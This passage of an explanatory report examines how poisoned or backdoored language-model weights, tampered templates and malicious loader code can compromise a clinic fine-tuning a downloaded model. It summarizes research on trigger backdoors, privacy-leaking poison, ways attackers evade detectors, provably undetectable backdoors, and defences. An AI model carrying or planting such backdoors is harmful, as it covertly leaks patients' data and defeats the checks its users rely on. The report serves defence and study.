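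A signature covers only the files that the publisher signed. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates that wrap each user's message in fixed text. Publishers often sign the weights but not the templates, so an attacker can change a template without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole bundle and checking it each time the model runs prevents the attack.

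Compressed copies cause a further problem because many people run a quantized version of a model that a third party has made from the developer's weights. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of such files on Hugging Face. None gave enough detail for an outsider to rebuild its files bit for bit. In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published information. When they supplied two missing settings, they rebuilt seven of eight files exactly. Publishers could therefore solve much of the problem by disclosing how they made the files.

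Even a perfect rebuild only shows that the third party quantized the source weights honestly. If those weights are malicious, the rebuilt file will still match, and it will also be malicious. The quantization attack by Song and colleagues, in which honest rounding brings out hidden misbehaviour, would pass this check. A simpler way for the clinic to avoid a dishonest third party is to download the developer's full-precision weights and quantize them itself.

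### Whether the code is safe, and what attackers have done so far

Some older model formats can run commands when a user loads the file. The safetensors format stores only numbers and a description of them, so loading it does not run a program. The format does not help with models whose unusual design requires program files from the publisher. Li and colleagues hid their attack in such files. They cite a count of more than 45,000 repositories with code that runs automatically, and none of the five platforms in that count isolates the code from the rest of the user's machine. Malware scanners look for known kinds of harm, and the ones Li and colleagues tried missed their code.

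The confirmed incidents on public hubs have involved harmful code in model files. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that could run such code on the user's machine. In 2025 ReversingLabs, another security company, found two models that opened a connection to an outside server. Their files were deliberately broken in a way the platform's scanner did not handle, but the harmful code still ran.

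There seems to be no confirmed case of a public model whose weights were designed to leak a user's training data. This is only mildly reassuring, because such an attack would be harder to detect than malware, which contacts a server that investigators can trace. Poisoned weights do nothing unusual until a victim has trained on private records, and the theft then looks like ordinary queries to the victim's service.

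### Why good scores are weak evidence

Perplexity and benchmark scores average a model's performance over ordinary text and tasks, and the attacker can leave that performance almost unchanged. Suppose the clinic measures a model's average loss on 10,000 passages, five of which resemble records the attacker targeted. If the poison raised the loss on each of those five by 2.0, the average would rise by 0.001.

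Tanveer's experiment shows that a model can be altered with little effect on its ordinary behaviour. In less than six minutes, he changed about 0.0002% of the weights in Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.78 billion weights, so that a trigger made it output a chosen string. On eight test prompts, the altered and original models predicted the same most likely next token at every position, and the average KL divergence between their predictions was 0.000015. Two copies of GPT-2 that he fine-tuned identically except for the random seed differed by 0.0566, almost 3,800 times as much. Eight prompts are a very small test, and Phi-2 and GPT-2 are different models, but no user would notice a change this small among the normal differences between models nobody has tampered with.

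A poisoned model can even look like the better choice. The hidden instruction that Zhang and colleagues planted raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of following instructions, from 28.0% to 33.0%.

More basically, testing the download reveals so little because the model has not yet been trained on the private records, so it cannot leak them. Users can test for the leak itself only after fine-tuning.

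### What current detectors can find

Most research on detecting poisoned models concerns backdoors that a trigger phrase activates. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that exploits the tendency of such models to memorize the examples used to poison them. The scanner prompts the model with the special tokens that normally structure a chat, which makes the model output some of this memorized text. The scanner then tests phrases from that text. A phrase is suspicious if the model's attention focuses on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and if it makes the output unusually predictable.

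According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and none of the 13 clean ones. But 13 is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts a trusted original's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Because ordinary fine-tuning also amplifies some tokens, it then compares these scores with those from about five benign fine-tuned copies. Tanveer's scanner combines several kinds of evidence and can work without the original model.

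| Detector | What it needs | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | The weights | 36 of 41 poisoned models found, 0 of 13 clean ones flagged | Less reliable when the trigger leads to varied outputs |
| Khilar | The weights, the trusted original and honest fine-tuned copies | A word of the trigger named in 14 of 14 models | An attacker who knows the method can defeat it |
| Tanveer | The weights, and ideally the original | 4 of 5 poisoned models identified | Rated all 17 clean models "suspicious" |

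Khilar directly tested the weakness in the table. When the attacker added the detector's score to the training objective as a penalty, the detector no longer identified the trigger in any of the models, while the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy did not fall. The models in these tests were also small, mostly well under a billion weights. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) sums up a research programme by the US intelligence community. It reports that weight analysis works best on small models and degrades badly on large ones. Searching for the trigger did better but took far more computation. The programme also found that models nobody has tampered with develop similar weaknesses, so a positive result does not prove an attack.

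A privacy backdoor is even harder for these tools to detect because it may have no trigger, as in the poisoned models of Rashid and colleagues. Microsoft's scanner would also have little to extract from those models, since gradient ascent makes the text the attacker used less probable. Wen and colleagues instead make the model memorize the targeted records before release, so sampling from their poisoned model might reveal some of those records, though nobody seems to have tried this.

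Zhang and colleagues' hidden instruction acts as a trigger, but the output depends on the victim's data, and Microsoft calls this kind of backdoor more challenging. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. It tested random sampling, the idea behind the scanner's first step, on a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter, and only one of 512 outputs was related to it.

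Khilar's method has a different drawback for the clinic: it requires a trusted original, and a clinic that has one can simply train from that. The method would be useful mainly when a stranger's model offers something the original lacks, such as extra training on medical text.

Even if the clinic found a backdoor, it might not be able to remove it. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the standard removal methods and found that none suits their own attack. For instance, methods that unlearn a backdoor usually have to identify the trigger first.

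### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors may not solve the problem in general. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker can build some backdoors that no efficient test can detect. In the paper's example, a bank buys a classifier for loan applications, and the attacker can use a secret key to get any application approved by altering it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount.

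Undetectable here has a precise meaning. For every test A that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time,

|Pr[A flags a backdoored model] − Pr[A flags an honest model]|

must be negligible. The test may flag as many models as it likes, but it flags honest and backdoored ones at practically the same rate.

The paper gives two kinds of construction. The first works for any classifier, but hides the backdoor only from someone who can query the model without inspecting its internals. The attacker adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature. If it does, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise, it gives the original classifier's answer. A tester would have to forge a signature to find any input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The paper also shows how to make this backdoor survive further training.

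The second kind of backdoor stays hidden even from someone who can read all the weights and the training data. It applies to two types of simple network that begin with a layer of random numbers. The attacker trains the network honestly but chooses those numbers so that they only look random. Distinguishing them from truly random numbers would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. For one type of network, the problem is Continuous Learning With Errors, which concerns noisy equations, and for the other it is Sparse PCA, which concerns finding a faint pattern in a few of many dimensions.

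These networks have a single hidden layer, so the proof has little bearing on modern models. Later papers cover networks closer to modern ones. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes backdoors in deep networks that stay hidden, apart from a small error, even from a tester with unlimited computing power. The first layer still has to be a fixed random matrix, which ordinary language models do not have. The paper also notes that one of the 2022 constructions is flawed, because even without the key, anyone can efficiently find manipulated inputs at least as strong as those the key provides.

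In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) study the case closest to that of a user who downloads a model. They add a backdoor to pretrained image classifiers and hide it by adding random noise to the weights. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked more than 93% of the time, and three existing detectors did little better than guessing. They prove that a tester can't distinguish the backdoored model from a clean model with similar noise. Anyone who has the developer's original file could still see that the weights have changed by comparing hashes, so the attack works best on a user who has nothing to compare with.

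*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) partly answers these results. An attacker who installs the rule for recognizing triggers only by training the model on labelled examples relies on the training procedure to learn that rule. A defender with as many examples could therefore learn it too, and the attacker can't install a rule this way if it is too hard for anyone to learn. The argument is sound but of limited use to the clinic, which has no examples of triggers. It also doesn't cover attackers who write to the weights directly, as in the cryptographic constructions.

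None of these theorems concerns a model that leaks data from later training, so they do not prove that privacy backdoors are undetectable, but they rule out a scanner that could certify any model as clean. Defences that don't depend on detection avoid this problem. One is differentially private fine-tuning, whose limit on leakage holds for any starting weights. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor's effect without finding it. The method requires the correct answers to have a known mathematical structure, which they lack when the task is drafting a visit note.

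### What law and official guidance require

If the clinic is in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives patients a right to have their data erased without undue delay, with exceptions such as when another law requires the clinic to keep medical records. The GDPR also requires security measures appropriate to the risk, including regular tests of whether they work. It does not mention machine learning models or unlearning.

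The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, adopted Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract the data from the model and the likelihood that someone could obtain it through queries are both insignificant. The assessment has to consider all the means an attacker is reasonably likely to use. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) argues that the usual measure of membership inference, the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, fits this legal standard.

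Ronaghi and colleagues built a model from family-practice notes, and it often repeated patients' records word for word. A model like that would clearly fail the Board's test, so the clinic would have to treat the fine-tuned model as personal data, and a deletion request could extend to it. The Board also expects an organisation that uses someone else's model to check whether the developer obtained the training data lawfully. That check would not reveal whether the weights will leak the clinic's own data.

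The EU's AI Act addresses the attack more directly. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, against attacks on confidentiality and against "model poisoning", which it describes as manipulation of pretrained components used in training. However, the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. A tool that only drafts notes may not count as high-risk.

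NIST's voluntary 2025 taxonomy of attacks lists poisoning and privacy attacks as separate categories, but a base model poisoned to leak private data belongs in both. An organisation that assigns the two risks to different teams could easily overlook such a model.

Li and colleagues cite a 2024 inspection in which South Korea's privacy regulator found national identity and credit-card numbers in the training data of six AI providers. A clinic therefore cannot safely assume that its own filters have removed all sensitive data.

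### What the clinic can do

No single measure protects against every attack. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* found in its own tests that defences designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely work against attacks from another. The table compares the clinic's main options other than differentially private training.

| Measure | Cost | What it helps with | What it leaves open |
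|---|---|---|---|
| Use the developer's original release and verify its hash | A few minutes, and no models adapted by strangers | Tampering by anyone except the developer | A dishonest or hacked developer |
| Refuse models that need their own code | A smaller choice of models | Malicious code | Poisoned weights |
| Plant test records and try to extract them | At least one extra training run | Measuring how much the model leaks in general | Leaks of records that the attacker targeted |
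| Return only text, limit queries and shut down old versions | Very little | Membership tests, and comparisons before and after a deletion | Extraction through ordinary replies |
| Retrain from another base model | A full fine-tuning run and new quality checks | Poison in the old starting weights | Poison in the new ones |

Verifying the original release gives the most protection for the effort. A clinic that gets the original model from its developer avoids the attacker's altered copy. But it also has to avoid models that a stranger has already adapted to medicine, the kind of bait the *PreCurious* attack uses. If it needs a medical model, it can train the original on public medical text first.

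The clinic could write test records for 200 invented patients and add a random half of them to the training data. It would use a separate training run, so that the invented patients never appear in real drafts. After fine-tuning, it would prompt the model with the start of each record and count the correct completions. The 100 unused records show how many the model would complete by chance. A second run from an independently obtained base model would show whether the leak is unusually large, since unpoisoned models leak too.

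Even if the model completes none of the 100 planted records, the true completion rate could be about 3%, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. That would be 600 of 20,000 similar notes. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that the outcome depends strongly on which records the tester plants, and that an average can hide a severe leak of a few records. The planted patients should therefore include some with rare diseases and some with close relatives in the data.

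An attacker also can't have targeted invented patients, so a test that uses them could miss poison that affects only its targets, though it would catch poison that spreads to similar records, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments. The test would also miss a hidden instruction unless the clinic happened to guess the wording.

The clinic can also use these records to test a deletion. It would unlearn 20 of the 100 planted patients and repeat the prompts. The results for those 20 should now resemble the results for patients whose records it never used, and the other 80 should leak no more than before. If the 80 leak more, that would be a sign that the unlearning method endangers patients whose records remain, but the clinic would need the four-way comparison with a clean base model to separate the effect of poison from that of unlearning.

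The clinic loses almost nothing by withholding loss values, because a doctor who wants a draft note has no use for them. It should withhold token probabilities too, since an attacker can calculate the loss from them. Shutting down the old model when the new one goes live prevents attackers from querying both, but they can still compare the new model's answers with any they saved from the old one. A limit on queries would slow the hidden-instruction attack, which took 15,000 replies to recover about 40% of the queries in one test.

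Retraining from another base model makes most sense when a patient asks for deletion. If the clinic planned to retrain anyway, fine-tuning takes about as much compute from either base model, and the extra work is checking that the new model writes good notes. This is not exact unlearning, which requires the same starting weights. But the departing patient's notes have no influence on the new model, and the clinic no longer trains the old poisoned weights on the retained notes. The clinic would still have to verify the new base model as carefully as it should have verified the old one.
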